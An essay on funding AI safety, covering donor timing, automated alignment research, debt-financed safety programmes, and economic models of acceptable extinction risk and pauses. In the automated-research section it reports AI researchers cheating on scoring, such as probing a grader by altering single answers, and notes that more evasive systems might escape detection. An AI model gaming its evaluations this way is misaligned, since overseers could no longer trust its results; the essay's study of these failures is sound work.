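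Carol N (2026), in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, reports that in a draft MacAskill estimated that a large donor might give away 5 percent of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. She recommends 30 to 50 percent. (Her post also suggests giving money to a programme run by Manifund, the organisation that published it, so it isn't entirely disinterested.)

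Her main argument is that other donors are also getting richer. A billion dollars given this year might be half of the field's funding. If that billion grew tenfold while other donors' AI shares did the same, the resulting $10 billion might be only 1 percent of a trillion dollars in annual funding. If the good a donation does depends on its share of total funding, the extra money brings no advantage. Her argument is plausible because many future donors own shares in AI companies. According to The Counterfactual, a blog, the OpenAI Foundation holds equity worth $180 billion, and Anthropic's founders have pledged to donate 80 percent of their wealth. But if AI systems could do useful safety research on a huge scale, a later dollar would lose much less of its value.

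Carol N also argues that new organisations need time to work out what to do and earn people's trust. One of her readers adds examples from disaster preparation, such as building pilot factories and growing plants under nuclear winter conditions. More computing power would not make the plants ripen much sooner.

MacAskill shares some of this concern. He worries that his argument could fail if philanthropists need to learn from a long series of real-world attempts, which no amount of thinking could speed up. He and Fin Moorhouse had already argued in *Preparing for the intelligence explosion* (2025) that people cannot always leave the problems of an intelligence explosion to future AI systems. He also thinks some futures in which humanity survives are far better than others, as Carol N explains in reply to a comment. Someone who mainly wants to improve those futures has more reason to save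 than someone who mainly wants to prevent extinction.

### What automated researchers have achieved

In April 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI systems do alignment research, which aims to make AI behave as people intend. The task was to train a strong model on answers from a weaker one, some of which were wrong. They chose it because it resembles people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and a score of 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

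Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which could run their own experiments and share results, reached 0.97 in five days. Their combined 800 hours of work cost about $18,000.

The comparison makes the AI systems look better than they are, because they could submit unlimited answers for scoring and use the scores to improve. Some of them cheated, for example by changing a single answer and working out the correct one from whether the score rose. Their best method also worked on mathematics and programming problems, but another of their best methods failed on programming. When Wen and colleagues tried one leading method on a much larger model with Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

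Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested a wider range of bad behaviour. The ten kinds they chose included deception, flattery and revealing private information. For each one, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to retrain a small model so that it behaved better without becoming much worse at other tasks. Each attempt could use one graphics chip for about half an hour, and the search lasted up to 48 hours. On a test that the copies of Claude had never seen, the retrained models did better than the originals for all ten behaviours. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

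Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten problems. The AI researchers found a better method for each of the seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. However, the people could not test and improve their ideas, while the winning AI method was one of roughly 150. A fairer comparison would let both groups learn from their failures. Starting the AI researchers with a human idea did not improve their results.

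Running an AI researcher cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person. Wen and colleagues' earlier figure was about $22, which also included the computing power for the experiments. If AI researchers are already this cheap, a fund has a reason to use them now. Waiting for better value makes sense only if the price will fall much further or the research will get much better.

In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its usual alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version Sonnet produced scored 65 percent on an automated test of its behaviour, compared with 72 percent for the released model. Sonnet used only about 2,400 training examples to produce it. This is closer to the work that a safety fund would want to pay for, but Sonnet was trying to raise the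 same kind of score that Chen and colleagues used to judge the result, so the model may have improved less in ways the test did not measure.

### Problems without a reliable score

The hardest safety question is whether a new AI system would behave well in a situation where bad behaviour could be catastrophic, and nobody can safely test this by putting it in that situation. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from Britain's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that automated research could therefore produce convincing but false assurances, even if the AIs doing the research weren't trying to deceive anyone. Training an AI to produce work that people approve of removes only the mistakes people notice.

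Combining many studies may not solve this. Suppose ten studies find that a system is safe, and each has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If the same AI model carried out all ten and relied on the same assumption each time, that chance could be 10 percent. Bowkis and colleagues expect AIs doing research to share more errors than human researchers do, because the AIs have similar training and may be copies of one model.

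Chen and colleagues recognise this limitation and study only problems that existing tests can measure. They caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. They note that the AI systems doing the research were not trying hard to avoid detection, and systems that tried harder might be caught less often.

People may still be most useful in deciding what to measure. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied AI systems that design new tests for AI and found that humans still played a pivotal role, especially in generating ideas. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, human ideas added nothing, perhaps because people had already chosen the tests. Spending now on better tests would make later automated research more valuable, whereas a fund that waited to spend might have plenty of cheap automated researchers but no reliable way to judge their work.

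Chen and colleagues also expect safety research to improve more slowly than capabilities research, because some failures may appear only when an AI works on a task for days. In six months, an AI researcher could run more than 8,000 half-hour experiments one after another, but only 26 week-long ones. More money would pay for more experiments at the same time, but it would not help much if researchers had to understand each result before designing the next experiment.

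A six-month pause just before AI becomes dangerous would give safety researchers time for 26 more week-long experiments. Bostrom (2026) argues that it would often be best to develop very capable AI quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully, though a badly managed pause could do more harm than good. Companies and governments would probably have to agree beforehand on how to enforce a pause.

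## Paying for safety with public debt

People have to do safety work before the transition, but they can pay for it afterwards. If a government borrows $400 billion for safety programmes and repays it twenty years later, and consumption grows by 10 percent a year, the taxpayers who repay it will be 7.4 times as rich as taxpayers today. Borrowing therefore seems to make the richer generation pay, while the argument against sacrifice assumes that the poorer one does.

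Economists and philosophers have worked out this idea in most detail for climate change, where the costs also come early and the benefits late.

### Cutting emissions without a sacrifice

Someone who burns coal harms other people by warming the climate but pays nothing for the harm. Economists call this an externality, and it usually means everyone could be better off. If a factory can avoid a tonne of emissions for $20, and that tonne does $50 of damage, both sides would gain if the people harmed paid the factory $30 to stop.

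However, most of the people whom present emissions will harm live in the future and cannot send money back. Broome and Foley (2015), in *A World Climate Bank*, illustrate a solution with two islands. Factories on Windward Island cover Leeward Island in smog, and the wind is too strong for the Leeward Islanders to send anything back in return for cleaner air. But if the Windward Islanders have been floating gifts downwind, they can cut their smog and keep some of the gifts. The Leeward Islanders then get fewer gifts but cleaner air, so both islands can gain. Similarly, the present generation gives later ones roads, factories and cities.

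Foley (2007), in *The Economic Fundamentals of Global Warming*, made the argument in terms of national output. Suppose a country consumes 75 percent of its output and invests 25 percent. It can shift 2 percent of output from roads to wind farms without consuming less. Its descendants inherit fewer roads and a cooler climate, and they are better off if the wind farms benefit them more than the missing roads would have. Foley thinks economists came to see climate policy as a sacrifice because they treated it as an addition to existing investment. If it replaces other investment, the discount rate matters much less, because both kinds of investment benefit later people.

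Rezai, Foley and Taylor (2010), in *Global Warming and Economic Externalities*, tested the claim in a growth model. Without climate policy, consumption per person eventually falls to almost 20 percent below its present level. Under the best policy, the world spends 1 to 2 percent of output on cutting emissions, and consumption ends up more than four times as high as it would without a policy. When η is 2, people in the first decade consume slightly less than they would without the policy, but when η is 3 this sacrifice disappears, because a higher η favours the poorer, earlier generations. The size of the gain depends on pessimistic assumptions about damage, since output in the model falls to zero if carbon dioxide reaches about twice its concentration at the time.

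Broome calls such a policy efficiency without sacrifice.

### What debt can and cannot move

A government that borrows to pay for AI safety research must still hire people alive today, who give up other work to do it. Broome and Foley therefore stress that public debt is "not literally borrowing from the future". People alive now lend the money, and when the debt falls due, future taxpayers repay whoever holds the bonds then.

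Paying for safety with debt instead of taxes changes what people give up today. If a government funds a safety programme with a tax on spending, people consume less. If it sells bonds, some investors buy them instead of financing a new warehouse, interest rates rise slightly, and companies drop their least profitable projects. People today can then consume as much as before, while their descendants inherit less capital but more safety.

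How much the descendants lose depends on what the displaced investment would have earned. Suppose the programme costs 10 percent of a year's output and displaces the same amount of investment. If that capital had earned 10 percent a year, with returns reinvested continuously, it would have been worth 74 percent of today's annual output after twenty years. If the economy had also grown by 10 percent a year, that would be only 10 percent of annual output at that time. If the capital had earned 21 percent a year instead, it would have been worth 90 percent of annual output at that time.

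In practice, some bond buyers will cut their consumption rather than their other investments. Part of the cost then falls on people alive today, but only on those who chose to lend.

The no-sacrifice claim is in one way easier to defend for AI safety than for climate policy. Broome concedes in *Efficiency and Future Generations* (2018) that because climate policy changes who is born and how many people there are, leaving equally beneficial resources does not guarantee that anyone in the future will be better off, and everyone might even be worse off. Arrhenius points out in *A World Climate Bank*, a reply to the proposal of the same name, that if a much larger population shared the same total resources, each person might have very little. Neither problem matters much over twenty years, because a woman who is 30 now would herself repay at 50 a debt that helped to keep her alive.

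### Interest and growth

According to the Center for American Progress, a policy institute, only three things determine whether a country's debt is stable relative to its output: the size of the debt, the government's deficit before interest, and the gap between the interest rate and the growth rate. For a single loan that the government neither repays nor adds to, the deficit drops out. If i is the real interest rate, the debt as a share of output changes over t years by a factor of

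e^((i − g)t).

The table shows a debt that starts at 10 percent of annual output in an economy growing 10 percent a year. The last column gives the loss of consumption today that would do as much harm as repaying the debt in twenty years, with δ at 1 percent and η at 2.

| Real interest rate | Debt after 20 years (share of output then) | Debt after 20 years (share of today's output) | Equivalent loss today (share of today's output) |
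|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.4% | 10% | 0.15% |
| 2.5% | 2.2% | 16% | 0.25% |
| 10% | 10% | 74% | 1.1% |
| 21% | 90% | 667% | 10% |

People who are 7.4 times as rich could carry a debt of 90 percent of output. Paying about 10 percent of output a year would stop the debt from growing relative to output and still leave them with 6.7 times today's income. But borrowing at 21 percent does not raise total wellbeing, because 21 percent is also the Ramsey rate. If the 30-year-old's share of a programme is $400, paying it now would hurt her as much as paying about $26,700 when she is 50.

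Thirty-year inflation-protected American bonds yielded roughly 2.5 percent in 2025. At that rate, she would repay $660, which would hurt her about as much as losing $10 hurts now.

A government that expects explosive growth therefore has a reason to borrow before investors expect it too. Chow and colleagues made the same point about philanthropists, who could borrow cheaply to do good today if markets were underestimating AI. Governments are better placed to do this because few foundations can borrow for thirty years at a government's interest rate.

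The government would have to borrow at a rate fixed for the full twenty years. If it borrowed for five years at 2.5 percent and then had to refinance at 21 percent for the other fifteen, the debt would reach 36 percent of output instead of 2.2 percent. It would also have to sell the bonds early, because it cannot lock in today's rate for money it borrows in 2032.

Public debt is much harder to use for climate policy. Broome and Foley wanted bonds lasting around 300 years, but long-term bonds usually last about fifty, and only a few governments could borrow for longer on reasonable terms. They therefore proposed a World Climate Bank, with income from carbon taxes or a claim on national tax revenues. Countries that left might lose membership of bodies such as the World Trade Organization. Paying for safety from an AI transition in the next decade or two does not require such a bank, because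 ordinary thirty-year government bonds would last long enough.

Debt with a low interest rate can still be costly for society as a whole, because the total cost depends on the return on the investment that the bonds displace. The interest rate affects how that cost is divided between taxpayers and lenders. Suppose the bonds pay 2.5 percent but displace investment that would have earned 21 percent. Descendants together still lose capital worth 90 percent of a year's output. Taxpayers bear only 2.2 percentage points of this loss, and the people who bought the bonds, or their heirs, bear the rest. If the lenders are foreigners, the borrowing country gains at their expense.

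### If lenders or the boom disappoint

Interest rates should rise once investors expect a boom or fear extinction, and governments may then no longer be able to borrow cheaply. A government might make rates rise sooner by announcing that it was borrowing because it expected incomes to rise sevenfold.

There has been little sign of this so far. Long-term yields fell around the AI releases that Andrews and Farboodi studied. In Maresca's model, which Marginal Revolution described, the safe rate is near zero even during a boom. If that is right, the government does not need to hurry.

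The boom may also fail to come. If growth stays at 2 percent, a debt of 10 percent of output at 2.5 percent interest grows to 11 percent after twenty years, which is still manageable even though taxpayers would be only 1.5 times as rich. At a fixed rate of 21 percent, the same debt would reach 447 percent of output. Long-term borrowing is therefore fairly safe before investors expect a boom but very dangerous afterwards. A government that had to borrow later could reduce the danger by issuing bonds whose payments rise and fall with national income.

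As Bove (2026) reports in *Before AI gains materialize, governments will have to deal with a ‘policy tradeoff’*, the rating agency Moody's has warned governments that the costs of AI may arrive years before the gains. The gains may also require new public spending. *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, a Brookings working paper, finds that growth has by far the largest effect on projected deficits, but it also accounts for longer lives and higher defence spending.

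Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, give another reason not to rely on growth to keep debt manageable. They consider a much milder boost from AI, which adds half a percentage point a year to productivity growth in most of the American economy. Federal debt is now 101 percent of annual output and is projected to reach 175 percent in thirty years. The boost would leave it 39 points below that projection, but 30 of those points depend on government spending growing more slowly than incomes. Higher output and higher interest rates together account for only 7. Dynan and colleagues doubt that spending would lag in this way, because apart from the largest benefit programmes, American governments have kept it roughly stable relative to output for decades.

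They also conclude that the Ramsey rule gives no ready guidance on whether AI justifies larger deficits. Households that expect to be richer may already be saving less, and nobody knows whether the country was saving the right amount before. This is a good objection to borrowing only to let people consume more now, but a weaker objection to borrowing for a safety programme whose benefits exceed its cost however the government pays for it.

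The debt burden also depends on how much the government spends. The $400 billion programme that Shulman and Thornley propose would add about 1.4 percent of GDP to America's debt, which is already 101 percent of GDP. But in the corrected version of Jones's model, the best response to a 5 percent risk is to spend 8.3 percent of output every year for ten years. If a government borrowed all of it at 21 percent interest while output grew at 10 percent a year, the resulting debt would reach about 150 percent of output after ten years and 450 percent after twenty. Even at 2.5 percent interest, it would reach 58 percent after ten years, though growth would then halve that ratio within another ten.

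### Who repays

Average income is a poor guide to who can afford to repay the debt. Suppose a worker earns $40,000 and her share of the debt is $4,000, which will grow to $6,600 in twenty years. If her income rises with the average, repaying it then will hurt her as much as losing $100 would now. If her income stays the same, it will hurt as much as losing $5,400 would now, so she would be better off paying the $4,000 now.

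In three of the four scenarios that Dynan and colleagues examine, all the extra income from AI goes to the richest fifth of the population. If a government then repaid its debt by taxing wages, the cost would fall on the people who had gained least. Taxes on profits and large fortunes would put the cost on those who had gained most, but a government that borrows today cannot be sure that a later one will impose them.

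Bondholders could also lose out. Cautious savers and pension funds hold many safe bonds, so people who missed the gains from AI shares might also earn only 2.5 percent a year on their savings.

### Broome's second-best solution

Broome thinks there is a better response to climate change than leaving the cost to later people. He and Foley accept what analyses by the economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus imply, that present people would consume less under the best policy. They think it is better for later generations to consume more than earlier ones, because investment turns goods now into more goods later. They propose borrowing because decades of negotiations have convinced them that governments will not accept the sacrifice.

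This reasoning may not carry over to explosive growth, because it assumes that capital earns more than the Ramsey rate. If capital earns only 10 percent while the Ramsey rate is 21 percent, a unit of investment held for twenty years is worth only a ninth of a unit of present consumption. In that case, paying for safety out of investment would be both the best policy and the easiest to get voters to accept. If capital earned 25 percent, Broome's view would hold again, and present people should pay by consuming less.

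Broome and Foley also admit that paying polluters to stop does not remove the injustice of the harm they do. Public borrowing to fund AI safety has a similar problem if AI companies create the danger and taxpayers pay to reduce it. In the climate plan, a carbon price would cover part of the cost, and a levy on risky AI development could likewise cover part of the cost of AI safety.

Lawlor (2016), in *The Absurdity of Economists’ Sacrifice-free Solutions to Climate Change*, argues that promising a solution without sacrifice could harm present and future people. With AI, such a promise would do harm if a government delayed a good safety programme because it could not borrow cheaply. A programme that costs $400 per person and gives each person a reduction in risk worth $10,000 to them is worth having even if present taxpayers pay for all of it.

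## What the same reasoning says about hurrying AI growth

Another way to trade consumption for safety is to develop AI more slowly, which reduces how much people can consume later. Suppose AI could raise growth from 2 to 10 percent a year starting now, but a country waits a year. Consumption is then about 8 percent lower at every later date than it would have been. After twenty years, people consume 6.8 times as much as today instead of 7.4 times. The difference is more than half of what an average person consumes today, but with η at 2, it lowers their wellbeing only as much as giving up 1.1 percent of a year's consumption would lower ours.

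The argument against sacrificing for richer descendants is also an argument against hurrying AI growth. If extra consumption does them too little good to justify sacrifices today, it also does too little good to justify a serious risk of extinction.

### Running a dangerous AI for a while

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones calculates how much risk is worth taking for faster growth. His simple model has an AI that raises consumption at the rate g while it runs, but each year has a chance h of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years, T, to run it. To keep the mathematics easy, all the growth and all the risk happen at once, and the survivors then consume the same amount forever. Expected wellbeing is proportional to

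e^(−hT) · u(c₀ · e^(gT)),

where c₀ is consumption today. As in Jones's Russian roulette model, another year of growth is worth its risk only while g is greater than h·v, where v is the value of a year of life divided by yearly consumption. Society should therefore run the AI until

v = g / h.

For the average American, v is about 6. If growth is 10 percent and the risk is 1 percent a year, g/h is 10, so the AI should run until people are rich enough for v to reach 10. How long this takes depends on η.

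| η | Years of running AI | Consumption afterwards (today = 1) | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the risk is 2 percent a year instead, g/h is only 5. Since v is already 6, society should not run the AI at any of these values of η. Jones says he made up both risk figures, so the table is useful for comparing values of η but not for deciding how long to run a real system.

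The simple model also makes AI look too attractive, because it assumes no growth without AI. *‘The AI Dilemma’* (Houlden 2024), an online extension of Jones's paper, includes consumption growth of 2 percent a year when the AI is off. With η just above 1, this shortens the best running time from 37 years to 15. With η at 2 and a risk of 1 percent a year, the best choice in the same model is never to switch the AI on if the discount rate is below 7 percent.

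### A single gamble

Jones's second model spreads growth over time but puts all the danger at the start. Society can adopt AI, which kills everyone immediately with probability p and otherwise raises growth to 10 percent, or it can do without AI and grow at 2 percent forever. If W is the total wellbeing that people can expect, the highest acceptable risk is

p* = 1 − W(without AI) / W(with AI).

With η at 2, a year of life brings wellbeing of 7 − 1/c, as in the earlier example. Adding up all future years gives

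W = 7/d − 1/(d + g),

where d is pure time preference plus the death rate minus the birth rate, which Jones sets at 2 percent. Without AI, W is 350 − 25, or 325. With AI it is 350 − 8.3, or 341.7. The highest acceptable risk is therefore 4.9 percent.

The ceiling on utility keeps this number low. No amount of consumption can raise W above 350, and ordinary growth would already provide 325. Even if AI gave everyone infinite consumption tomorrow, W would rise by only 25, and the acceptable risk would be 7.1 percent.

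The table shows the highest acceptable risk for other values of η. Jones does not report results for η = 1.5, so those figures come from applying his formula.

| η | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 17% | 34% | 38% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
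| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

With η at 1 or below, utility has no upper limit, so infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and therefore prefers an η above 1. He also points out that his model treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Anyone who thinks the chance of extinction is worse should accept less risk than the table allows.

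In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner make a similar comparison and get far lower figures. With η at 1.5, a discount rate of 3 percent and growth of 30 percent, they find an acceptable immediate extinction risk of only 0.28 percent. Most of the gap comes from different assumptions about the value of being alive. Jones infers it from what people pay to avoid dying, whereas Growiec and Prettner set wellbeing at zero for someone who consumes the bare minimum needed to survive. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum, which is hard to believe. If the ratio were 50, the same calculation would give an acceptable risk of 8.8 percent, close to what Jones's formula gives for the same η.

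Growiec and Prettner also consider a danger that never ends and grows as people consume more. They find that AI is then practically never worth developing if η is 1.5 or higher, because everyone who survives one year faces a greater risk in the next.

### If AI also makes people live longer

An AI that could raise growth to 10 percent a year might also cure cancer and heart disease. Jones considers the case where it cuts the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The acceptable risk then rises from 4.9 to 29 percent when η is 2, and from 1.9 to 26.5 percent when η is 3.

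Extra consumption adds little to the wellbeing of people near the ceiling, but an extra year of life adds a whole year's wellbeing. Jones describes lower mortality and existential risk as "in the same units". In the formula, halving the death rate lowers d from 2 to 1.5 percent, which raises the highest possible value of W from 350 to 467. A 25 percent chance of extinction would bring it back down to 350. Someone with a very high η would gain almost nothing from becoming richer, but should still accept a risk of about 25 percent in exchange for the longer lives.

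Lowering the discount rate reduces the acceptable risk without these medical gains but raises it with them. Suppose AI brings infinite consumption, η is 2, and we lower d from 2 to 0.55 percent. If death rates stay the same, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because extinction destroys a more valuable future and ordinary growth would eventually make people rich anyway. If AI halves the death rate, d is 0.55 percent without AI but 0.05 percent with it. The future with AI is then worth about eleven times as much, and the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 percent.

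Much of this increase comes from population growth. The model holds the birth rate constant, so when fewer people die, the population grows faster forever. In Jones's second example, the number of births each year stays the same and nobody discounts the future. Doubling lifespans then doubles the number of people alive at any time, which would justify a risk of up to 50 percent.

These figures compare having AI now with never having it. If a more cautious society could have the same medicine ten years later, the delay would not harm people born after that, but they would never be born if humanity died out first. A low discount rate is therefore a strong reason both to want the medicine eventually and to wait for it if waiting makes AI safer.

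### People who are dying or poor now

Anyone who would die during a ten-year delay has a strong reason to object to it. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people who are already alive. He compares developing superintelligence to having a risky operation for an otherwise fatal illness. Suppose people have an average of 40 years left without it. With it, they might keep the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds and live for another 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would raise their life expectancy if

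(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97 percent.

This limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If AI added only twenty years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent. Even with the full 1,400 years, the limit would be 44 percent for somebody who discounted later years of life by 3 percent a year. Pure time preference matters a great deal when the gain is centuries of life, though it barely affects the argument about richer descendants.

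The 97 percent also applies only to a choice between now and never, and Bostrom then asks how long we should wait. According to his summary, *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder 2021) found that we should stop waiting when the yearly percentage gain in safety equals the background risk. The same rule works for an individual. Suppose AI launched today would have a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, and safety research lowers this risk by a tenth each year. The first year of waiting raises the chance of surviving the launch from 50 to 55 percent, a relative gain of 10 percent. Someone with a 2.5 percent yearly chance of dying from other causes should therefore wait. After about nine years, the risk from AI is down to 20 percent. Another year would then raise the chance of survival from 80 to 82 percent, a relative gain of 2.5 percent, so she should stop waiting.

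Bostrom uses a constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year because it matches a life expectancy of 40 years. But he also says that 170,000 people die each day, which is about 0.8 percent of the world's population a year. At that rate, people should wait about eighteen years, until the risk is about 7 percent. The best delay would be somewhat shorter because the people alive today would age, but his assumption still makes delay look worse than it is.

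The average also hides a conflict between people with different life expectancies. A patient with a 30 percent chance of dying within a year should want to launch immediately, even at a risk of 50 percent, while a healthy 30-year-old should want to wait more than twenty years. Someone who expects to live for decades can't dismiss the patient's preference by saying that people will be rich, because she stands to lose her life, not just a larger income. Bostrom notes that more specialised AI systems might produce treatments for ageing without the dangers of a full launch, and most people could then wait much longer.

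Poorer people may also object to delay, since they should accept larger risks for growth. In Jones's second model, with η at 2 and no medical gains, someone who consumes half the American average should accept a 10 percent risk, twice what the average American should accept. That assumes her own consumption would also grow by 10 percent a year. If the gains went to shareholders, she would be taking the risk for their benefit. Governments can also help her without AI, by redistributing income.

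### Pauses and gradual adoption

A pause in AI development prevents new dangers from more capable models, but existing models keep running. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* therefore finds that a pause is worthwhile only if safety research makes enough progress during it. Its main scenario relies on forecasters' judgements instead of measurements. In that scenario, putting all computing power into safety first and resuming development later leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years, including all of it in the first two. They would not yet be much richer than people today, so a high η does little to reduce the weight of this loss.

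Houlden also calculated how long a pause should last if the yearly danger from AI falls the longer society waits. In the original results, pausing was beneficial only if η or the discount rate was low. In August 2025, Houlden added a correction explaining that the program had returned only locally optimal answers and that, with new code, pausing was worthwhile in more cases.

With η at 2, the model does support a long pause. Suppose running AI raises consumption growth from 2 to 30 percent a year but brings a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, and each year of waiting lowers that yearly risk by about a tenth. With a discount rate of 2 percent, the best pause lasts about 14 years. Society then runs the AI for about six years, at a total risk of 1.5 percent. If it couldn't pause, it would run the AI for only two and a half years, at a total risk of 2.4 percent. The pause is worthwhile because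 it makes AI safe enough to use for longer, and the consumption people lose by waiting is less valuable with η at 2.

A pause can also give people time to find out how dangerous a technology is. Jones reports a result by Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) that delaying the adoption of a technology with large benefits and large harms can be best if some of the harms are irreversible. A society that waits can still adopt the technology later, but it may be unable to undo the damage if it adopts too early.

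But some dangers become visible only when people use the technology. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a company that can learn both by waiting and by expanding a technology, but can't reverse an expansion. The company may know more than its regulator, and it may gain more from success or suffer less from disaster than everyone else. They prove that the regulator can secure the best worst-case result for society by limiting how far the company can expand in each period and adjusting the limit as evidence arrives. If the company expands more slowly than the limit allows, it does so because it sees value in waiting, and society benefits from that caution too.

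Koh and Sanguanmoo do not estimate how high the limit should be. That depends partly on η, because η affects how much society values getting the benefits sooner.

### Using the same η for delay and for safety

Anyone who uses a high η to argue against safety spending must also apply it to the cost of delay. In the example of a one-year wait, if average consumption today is $40,000, people in twenty years lose about $23,000 each. With η at 2 and δ at 1 percent, this loss is worth only about $370 in present consumption. It would be inconsistent to count the full $23,000 when arguing against a pause, but argue against a safety programme on the grounds that richer descendants hardly need money.

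The table uses Jones's second model to show how much a one-year delay must lower the chance of extinction to be worthwhile. It assumes that AI raises growth from 2 to 10 percent but does not change the death rate.

| η | Cost of the delay (years of present consumption) | Fall in extinction risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 0.72 percentage points |
| 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

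A critic of pauses could reasonably choose an η of 1 instead of 2, which makes the harm from lost growth about six times as large. But that choice also lowers the discount rate for ordinary consumption from 21 to 11 percent, and so weakens the case against saving for descendants.

Supporters of a pause face a different difficulty, because a high η does not reduce the harm from deaths. If AI would halve a death rate of 1 percent, an extra half a percent of the population dies in each year of delay. With η at 2, a year's delay must then lower the chance of extinction by about 0.65 percentage points to be justified, instead of 0.19 when these deaths are not counted.

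Some delays would easily meet this standard. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a new AI system would kill everyone if companies deployed it widely, and a two-year small-scale trial has a 50 percent chance of revealing the danger in time. The trial lowers the risk by 2.5 percentage points, which is enough to justify the delay at every value of η in the table, even if AI would halve the death rate.
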